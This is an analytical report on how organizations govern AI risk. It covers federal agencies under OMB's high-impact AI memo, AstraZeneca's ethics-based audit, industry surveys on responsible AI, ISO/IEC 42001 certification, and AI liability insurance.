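Independent accounts of government agencies are easier to find than those of companies, because auditors and reporters write them. Unlike companies, federal agencies had to manage the risks of "high-impact" AI, because the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) ordered them to and set a deadline. OMB's April 2025 memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, defines high-impact AI as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, safety or access to credit and housing.

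The agency must test each high-impact system before deployment. If it cannot see a vendor's code or data, it must test from outside, for example by sending queries and examining the outputs. It must also write an impact assessment, have a colleague who took no part in development review it, and get a signature from the official who accepts the risk. Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it, train the operators, make sure people can intervene, offer a way to appeal where appropriate, and collect feedback. After April 3, 2026, agencies had to stop using any high-impact system that did not comply.

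Most of this resembles what NIST recommends under Map, Measure and Manage. The main difference is that OMB required agencies to do it, and to shut the system down if they didn't. An agency that met the requirements in full would therefore be at level 4.

OMB also gave agencies several ways to avoid the requirements. Limited pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, and that officer can waive a practice that would raise risks or seriously impede critical operations. An agency can also decide that a system isn't high-impact. The memo's only penalty for missing the deadline is that the agency must stop using the system.

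The trade publication FedScoop contacted 28 agencies that April for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had the most work to do and seems to have done the most. It completed the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies, and moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. NASA said its one high-impact system had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that the independent review was incomplete and the monitoring was still in development.

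Other agencies reduced the work by reclassifying tools as not high-impact. The Energy Department did this with two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records system. These decisions may have been correct, since a tool like Copilot seldom decides anyone's rights, but agencies have an obvious incentive to classify tools this way. FedScoop found only one waiver in use, at the Energy Department, for a document search tool that was not even high-impact.

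The departments of Transportation, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security and Commerce (NIST's parent department) had posted no updated inventory and did not reply to FedScoop. Homeland Security was in a partial shutdown at the time. Still, agencies had been working on similar practices since March 2024 under an earlier Biden administration memo.

These results come mostly from agencies' own reports. An entry confirming that an agency tested a system doesn't show how well the system did. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, found the required information in Homeland Security's January 2026 inventory. The article also says the records have little detail on how immigration enforcement tools perform.

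### When an inspector looked

An AI inventory that lists no high-impact uses can mean little. The Small Business Administration was among the agencies that reported no high-impact AI in April 2026. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the agency's inspector general found in September that it had no process for identifying high-impact AI, had not convened its AI governance board and had not finished its AI strategy.

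The inspector general also found that the inventory omitted a pilot meant to detect fraud in pandemic loans. Managers said the pilot was not high-impact, although it could flag a borrower's loan as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed and seems to have the better argument, because OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes detecting the fraudulent use of government services. That presumption could be overcome if the agency showed that the flags are not a principal basis for its decisions. The agency accepted all six recommendations.

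Without the inspector general, an outsider could not have told this agency apart from one that had looked carefully and found nothing.

The IRS has had trouble with the first step, the inventory. It listed 126 active AI uses in June 2025, but auditors at the Government Accountability Office found the list incomplete. They also found that staff cuts had left too few skilled people to support or develop AI tools. The Treasury, the IRS's parent department, later released a public inventory with only 61 IRS uses, according to FedScoop, though the two lists may follow different rules on what to include. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the IRS had hundreds of AI uses and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them.

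The Defense Department follows its own "Responsible AI" approach, and OMB's memo does not cover national security systems. The department's digital and AI office has supported that approach since 2022, but GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) describes problems with collaboration and staffing there too. GAO also found that, as of January 2026, OMB's rules did not fully address eight of ten privacy challenges that experts had identified.

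The federal record is mixed, but it is evidence that a duty can get some organizations to level 4. Labor and Veterans Affairs reported pausing, withdrawing or retiring systems around the deadline, which a policy that exists only on paper doesn't lead to. Some of those systems may have been of little use anyway. Success and failure are also easier to see at agencies than at companies, because agencies must publish inventories and have inspectors general. Companies that say they follow NIST's framework have neither, so nobody can do the same count for them.

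### The case for a shared vocabulary

Defenders of the framework can reply that it was never meant to be enforced. Martin Stanley, an AI and cybersecurity researcher at NIST, argued in GovCIO Media that each organization has to choose its own measures because the same technology, such as image recognition, carries different risks in different settings. On this view, the framework's main contribution is a set of common terms. A hospital and its software supplier can both talk about mapping and measuring a risk, and lawmakers or purchasing departments can later use the same terms to write requirements.

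There is some evidence that voluntary NIST guidance can become something companies are expected to follow. The US Treasury released a version of the framework for financial companies, several state laws refer to it by name, and NIST's older Cybersecurity Framework, which began as voluntary guidance, is now a condition in some contracts. *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, predicts that a draft NIST profile on AI and cybersecurity could become a de facto benchmark for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs. This is plausible, though the profile is still a draft and law firms get work from such benchmarks.

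The federal government's own rules are a good test of NIST's influence, because no other rule-writer had easier access to its terms, but they provide less evidence of it. OMB's memo does not mention the framework and uses its own terms, such as "high-impact AI" and "minimum risk management practices". The OCC's 2026 framework for bank examiners uses six pillars of its own instead of NIST's four functions. Its subjects overlap heavily with NIST's, including testing, monitoring, vendors and human oversight, but that doesn't prove NIST's influence, because US bank regulators had guidance on validating and monitoring models in 2011, twelve years before NIST published its framework.

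Even a law or contract that names the framework can leave a supplier's obligations vague. The framework is so flexible that a supplier could satisfy a clause requiring "alignment with the NIST AI RMF" with a few pages of policy. The customer would also need to know whether the clause refers to version 1.0 or to the revision. A hospital that wants working controls from its supplier would do better to write specific ones into the contract, such as the right to see test results and a deadline for switching the system off after a serious error.

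## AstraZeneca and others: what happens inside a company after the policy is written

Outsiders seldom see how a company carries out its own AI policy, but the drugmaker AstraZeneca let Oxford researchers watch. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022) draws on 12 months of meetings and working documents and on interviews with 18 people. *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance* (Mökander, Sheth and colleagues, 2022) gives practical advice from the same program. AstraZeneca builds and buys AI for its own work, so it is a deployer, though much larger than most.

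The researchers were not fully independent of AstraZeneca, which funded Mökander's doctorate and employs three of the five people who wrote the second paper. Their praise of the program therefore calls for more caution than the problems they report, which the company had no interest in exaggerating.

### Starting without a legal duty

In November 2020 AstraZeneca's board published principles for the ethical use of data and AI. Under these principles, AI systems should be private and secure, explainable and transparent, fair, accountable, and "human-centric and socially beneficial". No law required this. The European Commission had not yet proposed the EU AI Act, and NIST would not release its framework for more than two years.

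AstraZeneca adopted its AI principles voluntarily. It wanted to help employees and partners avoid the risks of AI, and it expected the principles to strengthen its brand. It also wanted to manage legal risk, which included preparing for future laws. As a drugmaker, it had a head start because it already had procedures for sensitive data, quality and patient safety.

AstraZeneca let each business area design its own AI governance, as long as it fitted the company's principles. Centrally, it wrote a compliance document that made the principles more concrete and an online playbook on developing, testing and deploying AI. It also set up an advisory service for project teams and an "AI resolution board" to review high-risk uses, and it commissioned an outside audit. About four full-time staff coordinated this work in 2020 and 2021. The principles took more than six months to write and another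 year to embed. During the audit, people in some parts of the company still had not heard of the compliance document.

### Deciding what counts as AI

The company first had to decide which systems the principles covered. Its internal auditors worried that a narrow definition would miss risks, while some managers and statisticians in IT and research worried that a broad one would add paperwork to methods they had used for years. "We are not doing any AI projects," one manager objected, describing the work as large-scale analytics with standard statistical techniques.

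After what Mökander and colleagues call "countless meetings", the company stopped trying to define AI and listed examples instead. The rules don't cover a t-test (a standard check of whether two groups differ) when a researcher uses it to analyze data, but they do cover an automated statistical test that helps sort patients into the arms of a clinical trial, because it informs a decision about people. This approach would also cover the invented lender's credit score, however old its mathematics.

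AstraZeneca then rated the covered systems as low, medium or high risk, based on the harm a system could do to people or the company and how far it made decisions without human judgment. Higher-risk systems received more governance. The second criterion could underrate systems like the lender's drafting assistant. A human underwriter signs every memo, which would lower the assistant's rating, but the main danger is that underwriters stop reading the memos closely.

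The examples helped managers decide whether a given system was covered, but the company still had no inventory of its systems. The outside auditors therefore relied on the business areas to choose projects for close review, and a manager with a badly run project had little reason to suggest it. Following NIST's framework, which includes keeping an inventory, might have helped, although the IRS was required to keep one and auditors still found it incomplete.

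### Using existing processes

Mökander and colleagues advise companies to add AI checks to their existing processes. Developers could update the requirements they write for any new software, and purchasing staff could add ethical criteria to their usual review of suppliers. Employees tend to see a separate layer of AI rules as duplication and are more likely to cooperate with checks built into their usual work.

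The drawback is that the company's existing processes were uneven. The research division builds many of its own AI systems and has a central office that manages its data. The commercial division mostly uses analytics software to support other work, and its analytics are largely decentralized. Research staff typically thought about risk to patients, while commercial staff thought about financial or contractual risk. The two divisions could therefore rate similar systems differently and both believe they had followed the rules.

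The two papers don't quite agree on the remedy. Mökander and Floridi recommend running the same legal compliance checks everywhere and letting each division adapt a set of open-ended questions about risk. Mökander and colleagues doubt that a multinational can always check compliance against one standard, because laws differ between countries. They would rather give every division the same risk audit and let local managers justify their choices.

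Systems bought from other companies were even harder to audit. The compliance document called for robust, inclusive training data, so the auditors asked teams how they had collected and cleaned theirs. One employee, asked about a system from an outside partner, said "I don't know to be honest" and explained that attempts to get the data had failed. Both papers warn that managers may outsource their riskiest projects if bought systems face weaker requirements. This problem would be worse at the lender, which buys nearly all its AI.

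### What the audit did

A professional services firm, which the researchers had agreed not to name, carried out the audit over 14 weeks at the end of 2021, and AstraZeneca's internal audit department coordinated it. The auditors examined the company's overall governance and then a selection of projects. They interviewed decision-makers, read sample documents and asked open questions, such as what evidence would show that a system was fair.

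The auditors did not examine code or data or test any system's output. One participant complained that the discussion covered only basic assumptions and complete documentation, and said, "I don't see what this has to do with AI". Mökander and Floridi defend the approach because it requires less access to trade secrets and can improve systems before they are built. But they accept that such an audit can't establish the systems' effects over time.

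AstraZeneca's employees spent about 2,000 hours on the audit, roughly one person's working year, although the researchers describe it as relatively light. A company with 76,000 employees can spare that much time, but a regional lender with a handful of compliance staff would have to consider carefully whether it could.

The audit's most visible effect came before the auditors reported. Managers talked to their teams about the principles because the audit was coming, and business areas set up procedures so they could show they were following them. One employee worried that preparing for the audit was crowding out the purpose of the program. Federal agencies had a similar burst of activity around OMB's deadline, but AstraZeneca had set its own deadline and the results were for its own management.

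AstraZeneca clearly reached level 3, a written policy, but the evidence that it reached the higher levels is weaker. The company had a board that reviewed high-risk uses, but neither paper describes a project that the board stopped or changed. An outsider examined the company's procedures but did not test whether they worked on any particular system.

The researchers also set out to describe the program's difficulties, so they did not measure its effect on AI systems. Mökander and colleagues argue that ethics is hard to quantify and that metrics should mainly prompt discussion. This makes sense for fairness, which has many competing definitions, but less for the program itself, because a company can easily count how many systems it reviewed, altered or withdrew.

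The researchers' observations ended in the third quarter of 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. AstraZeneca's revenue was $26 billion when Mökander and Floridi wrote. It reached $54 billion in 2024, according to CDO Magazine's *Inside AstraZeneca's AI Strategy* (2025), an interview with the company's data chief, Brian Dummann. The program now has to cover a much larger business, and generative AI has probably made it harder to decide what falls within its scope, since employees can start using a chatbot without a project that anyone would think to review.

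### Deadlines and the people who review

No other named company has been as open as AstraZeneca, but researchers have studied an unnamed one. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes work inside a technology organization that wanted all its staff to adopt responsible AI, or RAI, processes. The researchers planned to improve its templates, checklists and audits, but found that staff resistance to using them was the bigger problem. The objection in the title resembles that of the AstraZeneca manager who was "not doing any AI projects". The researchers shadowed meetings and interviewed two governance staff and three data scientists, and warn against generalizing from one organization.

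*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, most of them interview studies. More than 120 mention that companies put building and launching products ahead of responsible AI work.

The product team usually sets the launch date and budget, and reviewers have to work within them. They run a quick test for bias when they would have preferred a deeper one. Senior managers often push back on requests for more time if the extra work would cost money or delay the launch. Some reviewers then move to better-funded work, and those who remain fear that their reviews are turning into box-ticking. Startups have even less time and money for reviews than large technology companies.

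The 120 are studies, not companies, and researchers who ask people about obstacles will be told about some. About 80% of the studies included participants from the United States. Many participants build AI products for others, so their experience may not match that of a lender or hospital that buys such products. Five of the nine people who wrote the review work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft has its own responsible AI program.

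The review also describes progress. In the early studies, fairness testing often depended on one determined employee. Since 2023, many interviewees have described regular procedures and specialized jobs, and some companies count good documentation toward an employee's performance targets. But a few studies of finance, human resources and healthcare found that companies formally required fairness testing and then rarely assigned anyone qualified to do it.

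Deng and colleagues describe several ways for staff to get coworkers to cooperate. Staff can make the work easier, for example by building checks into the tools that developers already use. They can also appeal to the company's reputation and long-term profit, although many interviewees thought that this produced superficial compliance. Two studies found that work on explaining AI decisions gained support once managers could see that customers wanted it. Citing regulation is also persuasive, especially where legal and compliance departments already have influence.

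Written principles may help too. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) surveyed product managers, who often decide what ships and when, and compared their practices with conditions in their companies. The odds of each practice were higher at companies with responsible AI principles, by factors ranging from 1.83 for protecting data privacy to 7.06 for responsible AI training. Privacy may show the smallest difference because the law already requires much of it. These are odds ratios, so they don't mean that training was seven times as common. The principles also may not be the cause, since a company that cares enough to write them would probably have trained its staff anyway.

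### Who can stop a launch

*Autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026), from the accounting and consulting firm EY, reports a February survey of 500 directors and executives at US technology companies with at least 5,000 employees. Half said that their AI governance or ethics leaders could halt a high-priority or revenue-generating project on their own authority if it failed the company's safety and ethics standards. Another 42% said that the board or chief executive had to intervene or approve.

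The answers describe only formal authority, since EY did not report how often anyone had used it. The executives also said that 52% of department-level AI initiatives were running without formal approval or oversight, and the governance leader may not know they exist. EY's headline that 85% of leaders put speed to market first is less informative, because the only alternative was "exhaustive" vetting before launch and "total" regulatory alignment, which few managers in any industry would choose.

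In September 2026 EY (2026) announced a second survey, of senior AI executives, and concluded that processes and controls were not keeping pace with deployment. Neely (2026), in *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*, summarizes the results for 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than $1 billion:

| Finding | Share | Base |
|---|---|---|
| Have a formal AI governance policy | 98% | All 202 |
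| Cannot detect unauthorized AI agents in their systems | 26% | All 202 |
| Bypassed governance to meet a deployment deadline | 47% | Probably all 202 |
| Had an AI incident with material negative effects | 36% | Probably all 202 |
| Found problems through formal assurance reviews | 92% | Only companies that use such reviews |

Neely, a governance adviser in Sydney, gives the 47% and 36% in a sentence about companies piloting or deploying AI agents, which make up 91% of the sample. But Gonzalez (2026), in *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*, an article in the trade publication Compliance Week, reports the 47% as a share of AI decision-makers in general. The 47% is about 95 companies if it applies to the whole sample and 86 if it applies only to those piloting or deploying agents, so the difference hardly matters.

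If the base is all 202 companies, at least 45% had a policy and had also bypassed their governance. This is strong evidence that a policy alone doesn't control deployment. The figure may overstate the problem, because a company that skipped one review counts the same as a company that skips them every month.

The 92% figure is harder to interpret because Neely does not say how many companies use formal assurance reviews, how serious the problems were, or how often a review changed a decision, though he says some did. EY also sells assurance services, so it benefits from the finding. Still, this is one of the few survey results about reviews that affect deployments, which level 4 requires.

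In early 2026, the accounting firm Grant Thornton surveyed nearly 1,000 US business leaders and found that 78% lacked full confidence that they could pass an independent audit of their AI governance within 90 days. That figure includes people who were fairly confident, so it is weak evidence that their companies would fail.

IANS's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026) is more useful because it covers both a framework and specific controls. The cybersecurity research firm surveyed 113 chief information security officers. While 61% said they were aligning with the NIST framework, only 31% logged and monitored the prompts people gave to AI systems, and 16% used red teaming designed for AI. Even if every company that did this red teaming was also aligning with NIST, about three-quarters of the aligning companies did none. Some of them may reasonably leave it to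 their vendors. At least 49% of the aligning companies did not log and monitor prompts, which is harder to excuse.

### Internal power or outside pressure

Many people in AI governance argue that which framework a company chooses matters less than whether someone inside it owns the risk and can stop a launch. The evidence partly supports this. AstraZeneca's difficulties with scope, uneven divisions and secretive vendors would have come up under almost any framework. The interview studies describe reviewers who know what to test but have no control over the launch date. In the NIST simulation, system owners understood their tasks but seldom connected them to someone with authority, and McKinsey found higher maturity scores at companies with clear owners.

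However, none of these studies compares companies that use the same framework but give their reviewers different powers. AstraZeneca's missing inventory also suggests that the content of a framework matters somewhat. The view that internal power matters more than the framework is therefore reasonable, but nobody has tested it properly.

The main objection is that companies give reviewers the power to delay products only when someone outside forces them to. If so, advising a company to appoint a strong owner is useless, because a company under no pressure has no reason to grant that power. Deng and colleagues' findings on regulation and customer demand fit this view well, as do federal agencies' withdrawals of systems around OMB's deadline.

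AstraZeneca shows that companies don't always wait for a legal requirement, since it paid for staff, a review board and an audit before any AI law required them. But it was preparing for such laws in an industry used to regulators, and there is no public evidence that the review board ever used its power against a project. Pressure is not enough either, since some finance and healthcare companies have a testing requirement but no qualified testers.

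On balance, the cases suggest that the reply explains why most companies start and keep paying for reviews, while the argument about internal power explains what happens when a reviewer finds a problem a week before launch. The second conclusion is less certain because it rests mostly on what staff told interviewers.

Neely suggests that companies ask when an assurance review last changed a deployment decision, and he treats "never" as a sign of an untested record. This is a good question for a bank with 200 AI systems. The invented lender has only one assistant, so "never" might only mean that the first review went well. Its directors would learn more by asking whether the head of underwriting could suspend the assistant tomorrow without anyone's approval.

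## ISO/IEC 42001: a certificate that customers ask for

The directors of the invented lender can ask their head of underwriting who has the power to switch off the drafting assistant, but they can't easily ask that inside the software company that sold it to them. If the supplier has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, an outside auditor has examined how it manages its AI, and the lender can rely partly on that audit instead of checking for itself.

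A certificate is evidence of level 5, an outside check. Few companies have one, and most of those sell technology to others.

### From scope to certificate

Once the company has chosen the scope, it has to run the management system long enough to produce evidence for an auditor, including risk assessments, incident records, an internal audit and a review by top management. The certifier's auditors read the documents, then interview staff and check records to see whether people do what the documents describe. If they find a serious departure from the standard, the company has to correct it before it gets the certificate.

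Certificates are typically valid for three years, with annual audits in between, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), a comparison of the ISO standard, the NIST framework and the EU AI Act. These surveillance audits usually cover only part of the management system, and the certifier examines all of it again at renewal. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, was certified in November 2024 and passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings. On the usual schedule, its renewal is due in late 2027.

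The lender's supplier could replace the language model behind the assistant several times in the year between the auditors' visits. The auditors would check that the supplier had assessed each change, but not whether the new model invents more income figures than the old one.

### Who checks the certifiers

ISO writes the standard, but separate certifiers audit companies and issue the certificates. The company under audit pays the certifier, which gives the certifier some reason to be lenient. Accreditation is meant to counter this. A national accreditation body examines the certifier's competence, impartiality and procedures, and can then vouch for its work on a particular standard. Accredia, the Italian accreditation body, has done this for the French certifier Bureau Veritas, which reports in *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (2026) that Accredia assessed its auditors' qualifications and its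 processes.

A certifier can also operate without accreditation. Its audits may be good, but nobody has checked them. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF, 2024), then the worldwide association of accreditation bodies, warned that such audits look like any others on the surface. It also reported that the operators of its certificate database were detecting an estimated 20,000 fake certificates a year across all management standards.

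ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds rules for certifiers of AI management systems to the general auditing rules. According to ISO, auditors need specialized knowledge to judge how a company handles problems such as ethics, data quality and transparency. The standard covers the audit team, the length of the audit, surveillance, renewal, and suspension or withdrawal of a certificate. The provisions on length matter because a certifier that competes on price can most easily save money by sending fewer people for fewer days. The rules apply to audits of companies that use AI as well as those that develop it.

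Accreditation for this standard also came late in several countries. *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025) announced Canada's first accredited certifier in September 2025. In November 2025 BSI (2025), the British standards body and a large certifier, became the first to gain accreditation from the United Kingdom's accreditation service. The German certifier DQS got its American accreditation in February 2026. Some accredited certificates are older, including Amazon's, but a buyer who receives a certificate from 2024 or early 2025 should check who accredited the certifier, and when.

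### How many certificates there are

The best source on certification numbers is the ISO Survey, a yearly count of accredited certificates. The 2025 edition, which counts certificates valid on December 31, 2025, is the first to cover ISO/IEC 42001. *ISO Survey 2025*, an announcement from Global ACI, the IAF's successor, reports more than 3.28 million certificates across all the standards in the survey, including 1.61 million for ISO 9001, the quality standard.

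Companies that write about ISO/IEC 42001 usually quote rougher figures. ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, put the number of certified organizations at fewer than 500 in early 2026. In October the Malaysian technology company Aventra claimed to be one of fewer than 400 in a press release, *Among the Giants* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026). The number is very unlikely to have fallen while companies kept announcing new certificates, so at least one figure is probably wrong or out of date. Neither has a named source. Both companies benefit from making certificates look rare, since ISMS.online sells help with getting one and Aventra wants to stand out. The true number could be in the thousands.

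Even the ISO Survey is incomplete, because it leaves out unaccredited certificates. Accredited certificates are also hard to count. In 2024, the accreditation bodies' shared database, CertSearch, held only about half of the world's accredited management system certificates. The IAF then required certifiers to upload them, and Johnston (2025), in *IAF Mandatory Document 28 Drives Upload of Over 2.5 Million Certifications*, credits the rule with a large increase. But the German accreditation body, DAkkS, does not enforce the rule, and in *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database* it warns certifiers that uploading the data voluntarily may be unlawful. A count based on the database could therefore miss German certificates.

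Certification is very rare among companies that use AI. According to EVS's *ISO/IEC 42001*, a guide from the Estonian standards body, 20% of enterprises in the European Union used AI in 2025. The EU has about 1.5 million enterprises with ten or more employees, so roughly 300,000 of them used AI. Even if there were 5,000 certificates in the world, ten times the upper limit that ISMS.online gives, and EU companies held all of them, fewer than 2% of the companies using AI in the EU would be certified.

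Many more companies report an interest in the standard. In McKinsey's survey, 36% cited it as an influence, and BSI reports that 26% of organizations say they are taking steps to align with it. However, BSI sells the certificates, and "taking steps" could include something as minor as buying a copy of the standard.

### Who holds them

Nineteen holders that have publicized their certificates give a rough picture.

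| What the holder does | Number | Holders |
|---|---|---|
| Sells software, cloud or IT services | 13 | 42Gears, Airship, Amazon Web Services, Aventra, Dynascale, Genesys, G-P, Integral Ad Science, Loyalty Juggernaut, Orion Innovation, Snode, Sorsix, Vocalbeats.AI |
| Sells professional or financial services | 5 | Grant Thornton Austria, IQ-EQ, KPMG Canada, KPMG International, a large Spanish consultancy |
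| Public body | 1 | Saudi Standards, Metrology and Quality Organization |
| Hospital, retailer, bank or other lender | 0 | None |

This sample is small and not random. Software companies use certificates in their marketing, so they have more reason to issue a press release than a hospital does. Still, *ISO 42001 and Its Impact on Customer Trust*, a guide from BDO, an accounting firm that works on these certifications, is consistent with it. BDO considers certification most applicable to organizations that provide AI services to business customers or consumers, and finds it "less common" where a company uses AI only internally.

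The five professional and financial firms are not typical deployers. Their clients entrust them with confidential documents and may well want to know which AI tools will process those documents. Some of the firms also earn money from advising others on managing AI. A partner at KPMG Canada (2026) said that certification had given the firm "practical experience and insights we can share with clients". KPMG International got its certificate in December 2025, after member firms in four countries, according to Insurance-Canada.ca's *KPMG International becomes first Big Four international entity to attain ISO 42001* (2026). By July 2026 KPMG's Swiss firm had published a guide to obtaining one. BSI's *SASO is first organization in Saudi Arabia to achieve AIMS certification* (2026) describes the Saudi body as the country's first holder of a BSI certificate for AI management. That body's own work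 includes promoting standards.

So most of the certified deployers also have something to gain from displaying the certificate. A grocery chain that uses AI to schedule its staff has much less to gain, since its shoppers are unlikely to ask for one.

### What the scope leaves out

When Amazon announced its certificate, it covered four services: Q Business, Textract, Transcribe and Bedrock, through which companies use language models. Amazon sells many other AI services, and a customer who saw only the logo might assume that the certificate covered those too. The certificate also applies only to Amazon's side of the service. If the lender's supplier built the drafting assistant on Bedrock, it could truthfully advertise that the assistant runs on a certified service, even though no auditor had looked at the supplier or the lender.

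Integral Ad Science, which measures online advertising, later widened its certificate to cover two products that the original had left out, MarTech Series reports. This is normal, and BDO describes companies that begin with a core set of AI services and add others as the business requires. Starting small is also sensible because a company learns from its first audit, but a customer needs to know whether the certificate covers the product it is buying.

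The investor services firm IQ-EQ is the clearest example of a deployer. Its announcement links the certificate to "the safe adoption of AI across our global operations" (IQ-EQ, 2025). That phrase could describe every tool in every office or only a few approved ones. A client who wanted to know whether the certificate covered a program that summarizes investors' files, for example, would have to ask for the formal scope and the statement of applicability.

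Customers may not find such details in public. Genesys' *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, the contact-center software company's page about its certificate, lists the territorial relevance as global but names no products.

### Why customers ask

A company that buys AI software usually can't inspect the model or the data used to train it. According to BDO, buyers worry about where the models come from, how the vendor validated them and whether it used customers' data in training. Many buyers send vendors a security questionnaire before signing, and these now include questions about AI safeguards. A large vendor may have to fill in hundreds of slightly different questionnaires, and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives it one document to attach to each.

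Vendors describe the benefit in much the same terms. Airship, which sells software for communicating with customers, says in *Airship Achieves ISO 42001 Certification, Clearing the Path for Responsible Enterprise AI* (2026) that its certificate helps clients streamline procurement. Aventra goes further, claiming that clients can "entirely bypass" vendor reviews that take months. Doing so would be unwise, because the auditor did not test Aventra's software on the client's data, and the client will have to answer to its own customers and regulators if the software fails. Bureau Veritas, which sells the audits, also says that organizations remain responsible for the AI they use, whoever built it.

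Most of the evidence that buyers insist on the certificate comes from companies with an interest in saying so. CEN-CENELEC's *IFAN publishes full report of International Standards Users Survey 2025* describes a broader survey of 861 users of international standards, which was not specific to AI. It found that supplier requirements and regulation justify much of the daily use of standards, though quality and safety were the main reasons for adopting them. Evidence on public tenders is scarcer still, and there seems to be no published count of tenders that require the certificate. A government could make it a condition of bidding, but so few companies hold it that this would exclude most small suppliers.

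If the mechanism works as vendors describe, it also explains why so few deployers hold certificates. Business customers press their suppliers to get certified, and those suppliers press their own, but companies whose customers are individuals don't face this pressure. Borrowers don't send a lender questionnaires about its drafting assistant, and patients don't send them to a hospital. Sorsix, a North Macedonian company that supplies a national health system, has a certificate, according to SGS's *Digital News*. But that certificate doesn't cover the clinics that use its software, where a doctor might still accept every suggestion on the screen without reading it.

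BDO's account of what the certificates cover fits this explanation. Only some companies include their internal use of AI, and they do so where their stakeholders require it.

### What it costs

Certifiers usually quote a price for each client, so few prices are public. The company pays for the auditors' time every year, and some companies also hire a consultant to help them prepare. Staff time may well be the larger expense. AstraZeneca's 2,000-hour audit required similar material, although it was not an ISO audit. A small company with one AI product would need far fewer hours, but it would also have fewer people to spare.

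A company that is already certified to ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, pays less for ISO/IEC 42001 certification. The two standards share a structure, so the company can extend its existing procedures for internal audits, management reviews and correcting mistakes to cover AI. Bureau Veritas says that such companies often find it easier to prepare. iomtoday.co.im's *Isle of Man firm secures ISO certification for AI governance* (2026) reports that Dynascale, an Isle of Man company that sells AI and workforce software, obtained both certificates after one combined audit.

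The saving is limited because, according to BDO, there is "minimal overlap" between the two standards' technical controls. Encrypting loan files and limiting who can open them helps with ISO/IEC 27001 but does not show whether the assistant treats applicants fairly, so a company must do that part of the work from scratch.

This discount probably strengthens the bias toward vendors. Many software companies already have ISO/IEC 27001 because business customers have asked for it for years. Vocalbeats.AI, an app developer in Singapore, renewed its security and privacy certificates when it obtained the new one, according to The Datatech Times' *Vocalbeats.AI wins ISO/IEC 42001 certification for AI governance* (2026). Aventra and IQ-EQ also had ISO/IEC 27001 first. A regional lender or a hospital without it would have to build the whole management system, and fewer customers would ask for the certificate.

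### Insurers as a second source of pressure

Almost every company buys liability insurance, so insurers can reach companies that use AI but whose business customers would never ask about it. Since 2025 some insurers have been moving to exclude AI from ordinary policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that remove harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader AI exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals.

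Other companies assess AI systems before insuring them. Armilla began offering AI liability cover with underwriters at Lloyd's of London in 2025. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American startup, wrote its own standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, and combines audits against it with insurance.

These two approaches should have quite different effects. A company whose policy excludes AI altogether gains nothing from its insurer by improving its controls. It might use less AI, be more careful because it would pay for any damage itself, or not notice the exclusion. Cover that depends on an audit rewards better controls, much as some cyber insurers reward better security. This market is new and small, however, and although it could plausibly change deployers' practices, there seem to be no public figures on how many have changed them to get cover or a lower premium.

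### Does a certificate make a system safer?

The main objection to the standard is that a well-run process can produce a bad system. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper that proposes a way to score the risk of AI systems, points out that ISO/IEC 42001 has no list of the technical ways AI fails and no method for scoring a system's risk. The company being certified supplies both. Two suppliers with the same certificate could therefore sell the lender drafting assistants with very different error rates.

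The certificate has limited legal value under the EU AI Act because it doesn't give a company a presumption of compliance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the Act gives this presumption to companies that follow harmonized European standards, and ISO/IEC 42001 is not one of them. European committees are writing those standards separately, partly from ISO texts. ISMS.online calls ISO 42001 the "leading candidate" among the standards that companies could use to show compliance, which is therefore misleading, although a certified company will have done much of the work.

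Defenders of the standard can reply that testing a system once helps little if the system changes every few months. A company needs people who notice the change, test again and act on the result, and an audit of the management system checks for this. An audit can also expose uses of AI that management had not thought about. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* makes this point about AI agents, arguing that a certified company must at least have written down that the system takes actions.

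Direct evidence for this reply is weak. *CORTEX* cites studies of logistics and clinical organizations that reported greater resilience, a better reputation and more customer trust after they implemented the standard. But a company could gain a better reputation and more trust without making fewer mistakes. A convincing study would compare error rates or incidents at certified companies with those at similar uncertified ones, and check whether the certified companies were already better before the audit.

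Certifiers could also examine the AI systems themselves. The Spanish certifier Aenor came closer to this in July 2026, when it evaluated particular AI agents from the technology company Indra and certified that Indra had applied responsible AI principles in them. Bolsamania's *Indra obtiene la certificación de Aenor* (2026) reports that this was the first certificate of its type, which applies to AI built with Microsoft tools. The certificate gives a buyer more information about those agents than a management system certificate would, but it goes out of date faster and does not cover the next agent Indra builds. The two kinds of audit work better together, and ISO says that the rules for auditing AI management systems can form part of a wider scheme for certifying AI products.

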